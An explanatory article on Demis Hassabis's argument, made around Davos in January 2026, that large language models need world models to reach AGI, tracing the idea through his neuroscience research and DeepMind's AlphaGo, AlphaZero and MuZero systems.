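# Demis Hassabis's argument that large language models need world models to reach AGI

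## Who Hassabis is and what the terms mean

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, lack a proper model of the physical world. He thought AI probably needed one or two more breakthroughs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match the full range of human thought. He made the case in interviews around the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland.

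Headlines overstated Hassabis's claim. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune magazine that Hassabis was one of two experts who thought LLMs were "not a path to human-level intelligence". But in a Davos interview published a few days later by Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis said he was sure that large foundation models, which include LLMs, would be "the key component" of any final AGI system. He doubted whether they would be the only component.

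Part of the dispute that followed is over what "LLM", "world model" and "AGI" mean. Each term has more than one current meaning, and Hassabis's claim can be true, false or trivial depending on which meanings a speaker uses.

### Hassabis's career

Hassabis started out programming AI for computer games and studied computer science at Cambridge. He then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, studying memory and imagination, as he recounts in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive. Around 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.

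Two DeepMind systems, neither of them a language model, made Hassabis famous. AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to check, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and DeepMind then used it to predict the shapes of some 200 million proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

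In January 2026 he also ran the laboratory that develops Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. Google sells the kind of model he was criticising, but it also builds several of the systems that might supply what he says is missing, so he had commercial interests on both sides of the argument. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, according to the staff messages from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

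### Large language models and foundation models

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input into an output. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens, and keep adjusting the weights so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token really comes next. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the quantity to maximise as

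L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses, and Θ stands for the weights. Training raises the probability of "shattered" after "the glass rolled off the table and", and lowers that of "sang". Nothing in the formula refers to glass or gravity. If the network learns anything about them, it is because this helps it predict the next token, and how much it learns is an empirical question.

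After this stage, a network continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers train it further, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from model size. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models do produce their output one token at a time, but "it only predicts the next word" is a poor description of what the later training rewards.

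Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model in use as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt and returns an answer, with nothing carried over to the next call. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier remark only because the software around it resends the earlier conversation with each new question. This must all fit in the context window, the limited amount of input a model can take at once. A model can use new information within that window, which researchers call in-context learning. Developers can also add a searchable store of documents, or retrain the model and release a new version. None of these methods lets the model learn from its own work as it goes, and Hassabis counts that as a separate gap.

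A foundation model is any large model trained on broad data, which need not be text. Gemini also handles images, audio and video, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his team designed it that way from the beginning. Developers can cut a picture into patches and feed these to the network as a sequence, much as they do with words. The training data changes more than the mechanics do, because videos of falling glasses contain a good deal of information about timing and trajectory that the same number of sentences would leave out.

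The term "LLM" is not always reserved for text-only models. Van Duijn and colleagues say they use it for text-only and multimodal models alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 as "language systems", although it also describes GPT-5 as a model that processes images and audio. This matters a lot for the argument about physics, because the complaint that nobody can learn how objects behave from text alone has little force against a model trained on video. Hassabis's complaint seems to be broader. Cát Tiên's report on a CNBC podcast, *Google CEO DeepMind points out major vulnerabilities of modern AI models*, describes him as saying that even multimodal models such as Gemini 3 mostly recognise and recombine patterns in their data and do not grasp the rules that govern the world. On that reading, he uses "LLM" to include multimodal models such as his own company's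 Gemini 3.

### World models

The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, explains it using a loop between an agent and the world. The world's state consists of every object and its properties, such as position and speed. An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, takes an action that changes the state. The agent never has access to the whole state, but it gets observations, such as a camera image, and acts again.

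A world model is a learned stand-in for the step in which the state changes:

p(next state | state, action)

This is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives a fuller version that also predicts the next observation and the reward. If the agent has only partial observations, it must first infer the present state from everything it has observed and done so far. Feeding each prediction back into the model as the new present state extends the forecast by another step, though errors tend to compound. The agent can then plan by using these forecasts to compare several courses of action before committing to one.

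The action is easy to overlook in the formula. Suppose a glass is standing on a table, ten centimetres from the edge. Anyone who has read a few novels can describe someone pushing it and the glass falling and breaking, but predicting what a particular push will do is a different task. If the push sets the glass sliding at half a metre per second and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the glass stops after v²/(2μg), or about four centimetres, and stays on the table. At twice the speed it would need seventeen centimetres to stop, so it slides off. From a table of ordinary height, it lands about twenty-five centimetres beyond the edge, roughly 0.4 seconds after leaving it. If the push lands near the glass's rim, the glass may tip over before it slides at all.

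An LLM given these numbers can do the calculation, which is school physics. Predicting the result of each push a robot arm might make is harder when the model must work from a camera image of an unfamiliar table and isn't given the coefficient of friction.

People use "world model" in three senses. The first is an internal representation of the state of the world. For example, a pattern of activity in the network encodes that a glass is ten centimetres from the edge of a table. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term this way, defining a spatial world model as a structured representation of where objects are in three-dimensional space.

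Others mean a predictor that an agent can use for planning, one that predicts the outcomes of both the soft push and the hard one. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of work on robots and other agents that act in an environment, centres its definition on this kind of prediction. Under that definition, the model uses the history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions to forecast how the aspects relevant to the task will develop. Such a predictor need not produce pictures or a full description of the scene. For example, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero predicts only the quantities it needs for planning.

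In the third usage, a world model generates scenes that a user can explore, either as video or as a three-dimensional room where the user could walk up to the table and push the glass. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces how the term widened from the planning tool to these simulators. The best-known example is Google's Genie 3, which generates an environment frame by frame as the user moves through it. World Labs, which also builds such systems, warns that they aim at visual plausibility, so a city can look flawless from the air but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. Similarly, a generated glass might shatter realistically after a push that should have moved it four centimetres.

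A model that succeeds as a world model in one sense may fail in another. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that a model may infer a compact state that is good enough for decisions but render it poorly, while a video generator may produce realistic futures that are useless for control.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) observes that every LLM that generates text token by token fits the formula if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. This is correct, but it settles very little, because the dispute is about the state of a room or a machine. Adding a given token to a string always produces the same longer string, so the transition contains nothing to learn, and nobody doubted that LLMs could do this.

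Hassabis uses "world model" in more than one sense. In the interview with Kantrowitz, he began with Veo, Google's video generator, which he called "sort of a model of the physical world". He then described a world model as a system that understands the mechanics and causality of the world, and said AGI needs one for long-term planning and so that robots can imagine many trajectories before they move. This reasoning supports the need for a world model in the predictor sense. A video generator fits that sense only to the extent that its scenes respond correctly to an agent's actions.

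### Artificial general intelligence

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that, to count as AGI, a system would have to match every mental ability that people have, "and I mean all". He includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so the system must be able to come up with a theory of the order of general relativity, not just solve a hard conjecture. He also requires physical skill at the level of elite athletes. In Hassabis and Manyika, he adds that the system must be consistent. If it can solve Olympiad problems, it should not make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone rewords the question.

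Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do all this would be superintelligent. Hassabis replied that it would not, because individual humans have managed such things. Individual humans have managed each item on the list, but no one has managed them all. Hassabis defines AGI by what people throughout history have shown the human brain's architecture can do, so a machine could outdo every living person at most tasks and still fall short of AGI.

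The World Economic Forum, which hosted Hassabis, has an expert council on AGI that uses a lower bar. On a Forum podcast, Benjamin Larsen gave the council's working definition of AGI as a system that can perform tasks demanding human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings". This doesn't require a system to match athletes or come up with general relativity. Larsen thought that some systems already met the definition to some extent, though without the generality. Someone who adopts it can say that AGI has partly arrived with the models of early 2026, while Hassabis says it is still five to ten years away.

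Some forecasts differ for reasons other than how people define AGI. On the Davos stage with Hassabis, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI might be better than humans "at everything" in one to two years, perhaps a little longer. That is a high standard, and he and Hassabis disagree mainly about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

The argument about world models also depends partly on how AGI is defined. If AGI includes physical skill, such as handling glasses and tables, there is a strong case that it needs a predictor of physical consequences. To complete that case, one would have to show that purely reactive controllers, which map camera images straight to movements without an explicit forecast, fail on longer tasks. If AGI only has to work in digital settings, the need is much less obvious, because an agent that writes software must foresee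 what its edits will do but doesn't need to know how glass slides on wood. Under either definition, it remains open whether large foundation models will acquire the predictors they need through more training of the present kind, or whether someone will have to invent a new way of building them.

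## How Hassabis came to the argument, up to December 2025

Hassabis was studying how brains build models of the world about fifteen years before chatbots came to dominate the AI industry. Most of what he said about LLMs in 2026 has a precedent in that research or in the game-playing programs DeepMind later built.

### Imagined scenes and the hippocampus

Neurologists have long known that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can leave people unable to remember their own past. During his doctorate, Hassabis asked whether such people can still imagine things that never happened. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) gave ten short cues to five amnesic patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain, and to ten people without such damage, matched for age, education and IQ. Seven cues named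 ordinary settings such as a beach, a pub or a museum. The other three concerned the person's own future, such as a possible Christmas event. The researchers told everyone to invent something new and describe it as if they were standing in the scene.

The patients averaged 27.5 on a 60-point index of how rich the imagined experience was, and the others averaged 45.1. The patients could list things that belong in a museum or on a beach, but they had trouble combining them into one place. They made fewer than half as many remarks as the others about where things were, and several said that fragmentation was a problem. When asked to imagine a beach, some patients could imagine only the sky, according to the review *From memory to prospection*.

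Hassabis and his colleagues gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells to work with, but he did no better, so a lack of raw material did not seem to be the cause. They concluded that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting that holds the details of a scene together when people remember or imagine it.

The 2007 study had only five patients, and one of them imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes another patient like him. Both men had lost half the volume of the hippocampus on each side, but what remained was active in brain scans, which may explain why they could still imagine scenes. A later review, *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, supports the broader pattern, describing many patients with hippocampal damage who have severe difficulty imagining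 future or fictional events. But this evidence is about brains, and a machine might not need to work the same way. The 2007 study also did not test planning.

Ten years later, Hassabis made the connection to AI explicit in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review he wrote with colleagues. The review observed that the game-playing agents of the day mostly learned which action tended to bring reward in which situation, without forecasting what the action would do. Such agents need a lot of experience, and they adapt badly when a once-valuable outcome loses its value. People can instead run simulations in their heads, and rats may do something similar. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus resembles the activity seen when it later runs down one of the paths.

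The review went on to list abilities that AI still lacked, including an intuitive understanding of the physical world, learning from a handful of examples, transferring knowledge to new domains, and planning on several timescales at once. It also called continual learning a significant challenge, because neural networks are prone to losing old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It suggested that the hardest task might be to build an agent that plans hierarchically and is "truly creative".

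All three gaps that Hassabis stressed in January 2026 (physical understanding, learning after training, and original ideas) therefore appear in a 2017 paper, from before LLMs were important, so he did not make up the list to criticise his competitors' chatbots. But he and his colleagues arrived at it by comparing machines with people and animals, not by analysing what next-token prediction can and cannot learn, which requires experiments on the models.

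### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs show what Hassabis means by planning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined two kinds of neural network with a search through possible continuations. A policy network proposed plausible moves, and a value network estimated who was winning, so the search didn't have to play every line to the end. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself.

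AlphaZero trained without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules and a network with random weights. It then played itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the result of each game and the moves that the search had selected. As the network improved, the search found stronger moves, which gave the network better training targets.

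After four hours of this, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. In a hundred-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy of the program for each game.

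AlphaZero still depended on an exact simulator, which used the rules of the game to compute which moves were legal, what position each imagined move would lead to and when the game was over. A programmer can write down such rules for chess, but not for a physical setting like a kitchen. MuZero, the next program in the series, had to learn the effects of its moves from experience.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, with Hassabis among the co-authors, built MuZero from three learned functions:

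s⁰ = h(recent observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h encodes what the agent sees, such as a Go board or the last 32 frames of a video game, as a list of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰. The function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. This makes g the world model in the predictor sense, simplified to predict one next state instead of a probability for each possible next state. The function f takes a hidden state and predicts which actions look promising (p) and how much reward is still to come (v).

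MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of predicted futures. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows actions already in the tree until it reaches an untried action. It then calls g and f once to add that step, and passes the resulting estimate back up the path.

### A two-move example

In an invented video game, the agent can either pick up a coin or climb a ladder. Before any search, f gives the coin a probability of 0.6 and the ladder 0.4. For the coin, the model predicts 1 point now and 2 points later, 3 in total. For the ladder, it predicts 0 points now and 2.5 later. An agent that looked only one move ahead would take the coin.

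The next two simulations look one move further ahead. After taking the coin, the agent can walk on, which MuZero predicts will earn 0 points for that move and 1 more later, so the whole path is worth 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. After climbing the ladder, it can open a chest, which MuZero predicts will earn 4 points and 1 more later, so that path is worth 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. MuZero then averages all the simulations that began with the same move, which gives the coin a value of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and the ladder a value of (2.5 + 5)/2 = 3.75.

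To decide where to look next, the search picks the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average just calculated, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in the tree (1, for walking on) becomes 0 and the highest (5, for the chest) becomes 1. P(a) is the initial probability, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N is the total. The full formula has one more term, which is negligible in a search this small. The coin scores 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875 and the ladder 0.69 + 0.33 = 1.02, so the fifth simulation starts with the ladder. The second part of the score shrinks as more simulations try a move, which stops the search from settling on one move too early.

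DeepMind allowed MuZero 50 simulations per decision in video games. Suppose 12 of them start with the coin and 38 with the ladder. MuZero chooses in proportion to these counts, so it climbs the ladder with probability 0.76.

Suppose the agent climbs, opens the chest and finds only 1 point. Training moves the reward prediction for the chest from 4 towards 1. It moves the value predictions towards the points that actually followed, plus the search's estimate of what lay further ahead. It also moves the initial probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.24 and 0.76, the proportions from the search. Those proportions were based on a wrong guess about the chest, but later searches will use the corrected reward. Training minimises the sum of these three kinds of error over the present state and five imagined steps beyond it.

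MuZero's training does not require its hidden state to look like the screen. In *MuZero* (2020), a summary for general readers, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues justify this by saying that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops.

### How much the planning helped

MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. In Go, raising the search time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. These long searches worked almost as well with the learned model as with the real rules.

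In the Atari games, extra search helped much less. Scores levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate there than in Go. MuZero also played well with a single simulation per move, in effect without looking ahead. Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that searched more while learning improved faster and reached higher final scores, and a version trained without a model or any search scored far lower.

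This evidence only partly supports Hassabis's later argument. It shows that a machine can learn the consequences of its actions well enough to plan at a superhuman level, and that planning can help it learn better. But it also shows that a trained network keeps much of the benefit of planning, so it hardly needs to look ahead when it acts. Someone who thinks a large model could learn physical skills without an explicit simulator can also cite MuZero.

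### Why games are easier than the physical world

In Go, players can see the whole board, choose from a short list of legal moves and get an indisputable result. A program can also play millions of games at no risk. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games against itself. MuZero's largest Atari runs used 20 billion frames each, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A robot learning to move glasses around a table can't practise for that long because it would break too many of them, and it can see only what is in its camera's view.

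Scoring is also a problem. In a discussion with Manyika, Hassabis names three things that make a scientific problem suitable for present methods: a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Go and protein folding have all three. Tidying a kitchen without annoying anyone has a vast space of solutions but largely lacks the other two. MuZero no longer needed someone to write down the rules, but it still needed a score and huge amounts of practice. Its designers left two problems to others: modelling chance events and handling games with hidden information, such as poker.

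### The turn to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success upset Hassabis's plans. He told the mathematician Hannah Fry in a December 2025 podcast, which Versolexis transcribed, that he had meant to work towards AGI slowly in the laboratory while releasing specialised tools like AlphaFold. But chatbots turned out to work at scale, and people found them useful. He was pleased with the money and public attention this brought to the field, but said it had also created a "pretty crazy race condition" that made rigorous science harder. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group began building Gemini.

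Hassabis's older interests influenced Gemini's design. In remarks quoted in Sandbox Labs AI's *Beyond Language Models* (2025), he said that making Gemini multimodal from the start was harder than making a text-only model. He explained the choice at the All-In Summit in September 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed as *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said that to be truly general, a system has to understand the physical world and "not just the abstract world of languages or mathematics".

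By then this was company policy. On 20 May 2025, at Google's annual developer conference, Hassabis announced a plan to turn Gemini into a world model, as SiliconANGLE reported in *With a flurry of new model features* (2025). Google's statement, *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, says that the model should "make plans and imagine new experiences", just as the brain does. The words "imagine new experiences" closely echo the title of his 2007 paper. The plan was to extend a foundation model rather than replace it, and he maintained that position in Davos.

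### What he listed as missing in 2025

In a January 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him what it would take to get to AGI. In his answer, Hassabis listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, but not a model of the physical world. He added that current systems were strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. He also wanted a system that could invent a scientific hypothesis as well as prove someone else's. His examples of invention were creating the game of Go, rather than just playing it as AlphaGo did, and discovering relativity with the information Einstein had. He thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

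In August, Hassabis emphasized consistency on Google's own podcast, in the episode *Demis Hassabis on shipping momentum, better evals and world models* (2025). A few weeks earlier, a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the same model could still make mistakes in high-school mathematics. Hassabis called this "jagged intelligence", The Hans India reported in *Google DeepMind CEO*. He also discussed the scene generator Genie 3, and argued that a good way to test whether a system understands the world is to have it generate one.

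MuZero doesn't fit that test well, because it predicted the consequences of its actions in Go very well without needing to draw a board. A convincing picture also doesn't guarantee correct physics. By December, Hassabis had told Fry that the motion in Google's generated videos looked realistic to a casual viewer but only approximated Newton's laws, and was not accurate enough to rely on for robotics. His team was using game engines to set up simple physics tests, such as balls rolling down tracks, to measure the error.

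At the All-In Summit he was blunter, calling it "nonsense" for rivals to describe their models as "PhD intelligences". OpenAI had recently promoted GPT-5 in such terms, as Analytics India Magazine noted in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is 'Nonsense'*. Hassabis said the models had some PhD-level abilities, but a general intelligence would have them across the board. He listed creativity, consistency and continual learning as missing, and put AGI five to ten years away. He said scaling might be enough to get there, but he would bet that one or two breakthroughs were still needed and that they would come within about five years.

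Before Davos, Hassabis made the argument most fully in his December conversation with Fry. It came out the same month that he quarreled publicly with the AI researcher Yann LeCun over whether general intelligence exists. Hassabis admitted that language contained more about the world than he, or perhaps even linguists, had expected. But he thought it leaves out how things move and fit together in space, and sensations such as smell or the angle of a joint, which people learn by experience and seldom write down. Robots would need that kind of knowledge, and so would an assistant that takes in its surroundings through a pair of glasses.

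He also compared today's foundation models with his game programs, calling them "more like AlphaGo" because they start from what humans already know. He said the search on top, which in an LLM means the time it spends thinking before it answers, was still at an early stage. Models did not reliably use that time to check their work, and he guessed the field was "maybe" halfway there. An equivalent of AlphaZero, which would discover knowledge for itself, would have to come later.

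The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that AlphaGo's search was reliable because it could follow exact rules to a definite result. An LLM has something similar in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and Hassabis pointed out that models can generate almost unlimited training data in those fields. Most other questions have no such check, so a search guided by a poor model of the consequences can lead to a more elaborate mistake, like that of the agent that climbed a ladder for a nearly empty chest.

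Hassabis repeatedly cited inconsistency throughout the year and still wanted AI to produce original hypotheses, but other items on his list changed. In January he had said that models lacked reasoning, but he later said that they reasoned unreliably. He replaced long-term memory with a broader requirement that a system keep learning after its release. He also put much more emphasis on physical understanding as Google's own world models improved. In these answers he no longer mentioned two shortcomings from the 2017 review, learning from a few examples and transferring knowledge between domains. LLMs had made a good deal of progress on both.

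His forecast for AGI also moved later, despite the year's progress. In January 2025 he said three to five years, which means 2028 to 2030. In September he said five to ten, which means 2030 to 2035, and he repeated that range in December. He gave no reason for the later dates in either conversation. In the meantime Gemini had reached its Olympiad gold standard, and he told Fry that although the returns from scaling might be diminishing, he had not seen scaling hit a wall. These were rough ranges offered in interviews, so the shift may mean little, but he was not growing more confident that AGI was close. He described his laboratory's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and expected AGI to need both.

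## What Hassabis said in January 2026

Hassabis gave several interviews in January 2026 and shared a stage in Davos with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He told one interviewer that world models were essential for AGI, but on the main Davos panel he mentioned them only in his last answer.

### The CNBC podcast

Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach of the business broadcaster CNBC interviewed Hassabis in London for the first episode of their podcast, released on 15 January, a few days before the Davos meeting. The episode notes for The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026) list reasoning, planning and continual learning as what current models lack. According to the notes, Hassabis also explained "why world models will likely converge with today's LLMs". He expected the two to merge rather than compete, which had been Google's plan for Gemini since May 2025.

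An unofficial summary of the interview, Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), gives more of his reasoning. Hassabis said that LLMs were good at language and reasoning but did not understand the physical world. He described the video generator Veo as a stepping stone. Training on millions of hours of video teaches such a system that objects fall and liquids flow, but he thought it learned mostly surface patterns, while robots and scientific simulations need reliable predictions.

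He also wanted world models to be fast enough to run while a robot is deciding what to do. A robot that compares fifty possible pushes of a glass, each lasting two seconds, has to simulate a hundred seconds of motion before it moves. A generator that runs in real time would take a hundred seconds to do this, unless many copies ran at once. MuZero avoided most of this computation by predicting a compact hidden state instead of pictures. A world model for robots may have to do something similar, which would make it much less like Veo.

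### The Davos panel

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired the panel with Amodei, titled "The Day After AGI", and began by asking both men when AGI would arrive. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis answered that progress had been remarkable, but that coding and mathematics were easier to automate than other work, partly because people can verify the output. Tests can show within seconds whether a program works, but a chemist may have to make a predicted compound to find out whether it behaves as expected.

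Hassabis then said that current systems lacked some capabilities. His example, which was unrelated to physics, was coming up with a question or hypothesis, which he considered much harder than solving an existing problem. He thought machines would manage it eventually, though "there may be one or two missing ingredients". He was talking here about scientific creativity, although the phrase resembles the "one or two breakthroughs" of his other interviews.

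Hassabis and Amodei differed mainly over the self-improvement loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Amodei expected this loop to bring very powerful AI within a few years at most. Hassabis could see it working in coding and mathematics, but said nobody knew whether it would close completely. He said that closing it in messier fields might require AGI itself. His definition of AGI also includes robotics, which would slow the loop because researchers have to test robots physically.

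At the end, Minton Beddoes gave each man fifteen seconds to say what would have changed in a year. Amodei said to watch AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed, and added that world models and continual learning would "need to be cracked if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods".

This is weaker than saying that AGI needs a world model, because it makes research on world models a fallback. The two claims may still be compatible. If AI systems doing research invented a good world model themselves, AGI would contain one without people having to design it. But the loop might also produce an AGI without a world model, which would mean world models aren't essential. Hassabis didn't have time to say which he meant.

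### Jagged intelligence at Bloomberg House

Bloomberg's Emily Chang interviewed Hassabis at the company's Davos venue. The best available account is another unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), which quotes him in places. He returned to jagged intelligence, the uneven performance he had complained of in 2025, and said it limits what people can delegate. He said of an AI agent given a whole task, "It's no good for it to be good at 95% of that task", because users can hand a task over and forget about it only if the agent is good at all of it. This was one of his reasons for doubting Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

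Suppose an agent has to organise a conference in twenty steps. It gets nineteen right but books the hotel for the wrong week. The human organiser doesn't know which step went wrong, or whether any did, so she has to check all twenty. If each step independently had a 5% chance of failing, the agent would complete all twenty correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To get the whole job right 95% of the time, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

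Jaggedness makes this worse because the failures are hard to predict. If the agent always failed at hotels, the organiser could book the hotel herself and delegate the rest. But when a model solves Olympiad problems and then makes mistakes in high-school mathematics, it is hard to tell where it will fail next. In his December conversation with Hannah Fry, transcribed in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, Hassabis calls this inconsistency one of the key things that probably need fixing before AGI.

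His standard is too strict as a general rule for delegation. Managers delegate to fallible people all the time, and they check the work or make mistakes easy to undo. An agent that writes software can run tests after every step and repair what it broke, so it can be very useful without being perfect. The 95% problem is most serious where mistakes are discovered late, as with the hotel. Jaggedness is also a reliability problem, and more training of the present kind might reduce it. It is a reason not to call today's systems AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI needs a new idea.

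Hassabis told Chang he expected that new ideas would be needed. He guessed "one or two breakthroughs, maybe a small handful, less than five", a wider range than he gave elsewhere. His list included better long-term planning and world models, including DeepMind's Genie, which he works on himself. According to Stellar Moments, he put the odds that transformers alone would be enough at 50/50. Today's LLMs are built on the transformer, a network design invented at Google.

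### The interview with Kantrowitz

Kantrowitz recorded an interview with Hassabis in front of an audience in Davos and published it on 29 January. It is the most useful record of Hassabis's views that month because it is unabridged and Kantrowitz pressed him early on about what AI still lacked.

Hassabis did not think progress had stalled, and he told Kantrowitz that developers could still get much more out of existing designs and data. He considered it an open question whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough for AGI or whether one or two "really big, insightful innovations" would have to come first. If pushed, he said, he would probably choose the second. The possible breakthroughs he listed were continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only the important things, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He did not list world models, which came up later when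 Kantrowitz asked why he had once named an image generator as the Google system closest to AGI.

Hassabis was sure that the final AGI system would be built around large foundation models, and he explicitly rejected Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end. For him, the only open question was whether they are "a key component or the only component."

Hassabis cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples of the hybrid systems that interest him. AlphaGo ran a search program on top of its neural networks, which shows what a second component might be. He also mentioned AlphaEvolve, in which DeepMind combines LLMs with evolutionary methods to discover new knowledge. These methods repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best ones. An AGI built along these lines would have an LLM at its centre and other components around it.

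But Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that Google planned to combine video and images with everything else in one model. If that worked, the final system might be a single foundation model with nothing added, even if Google had needed a major breakthrough to build it. Whether AGI needs a breakthrough is therefore a separate question from whether it needs a second component, although Hassabis answered them together. Whether the transformer must be replaced is a third question. Researchers could find a new way for models to keep learning without replacing it, so his 50/50 estimate to Chang is compatible with his leaning towards breakthroughs.

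Hassabis's forecast is hard to test because he used "scaling" broadly. He told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation", and he counted a fairly new technique, having models reason before they answer, among the existing ones. He gave no rule for deciding whether continual learning achieved through a series of modest improvements would count as a breakthrough or as a result of scaling, so both he and someone who had bet on scaling could claim to be right.

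### The argument for world models

Hassabis made his case for world models in the answer about the image generator. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI must be able to plan over long periods in the real world.
2. Such planning needs a model of the world's mechanics and causality.
3. Today's systems have taken only the first steps towards such a model.
4. So today's systems need something more before they can be AGI.

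The first premise follows from his definition of AGI, which includes everything people can do. His example of a long-term plan was spending four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. He said people make such plans effortlessly, while current systems can plan only for the short term and on one timescale.

The example of a student choosing a degree fits the rest of the argument badly. She has to predict what employers will want and whether she will stick with the course. She doesn't need to know how far a glass slides on a table, and books and websites contain plenty of advice about careers. The example shows that an AGI must predict a long way ahead, but it gives no reason to think that knowledge of physics is what LLMs are missing. Hassabis's other example, a robot that imagines many possible trajectories before it moves, supports that claim much better.

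The second premise could become true by definition. MuZero played well even when it hardly looked ahead, because training had put much of the benefit of planning into its network. Someone could say that any system that acts sensibly over a long period must contain a world model, and then no experiment could disprove the premise. A testable version would need to be more specific, for instance that the system can predict the results of actions it has not taken. A robot that completed long, unfamiliar tasks but failed at such predictions would be evidence against that version.

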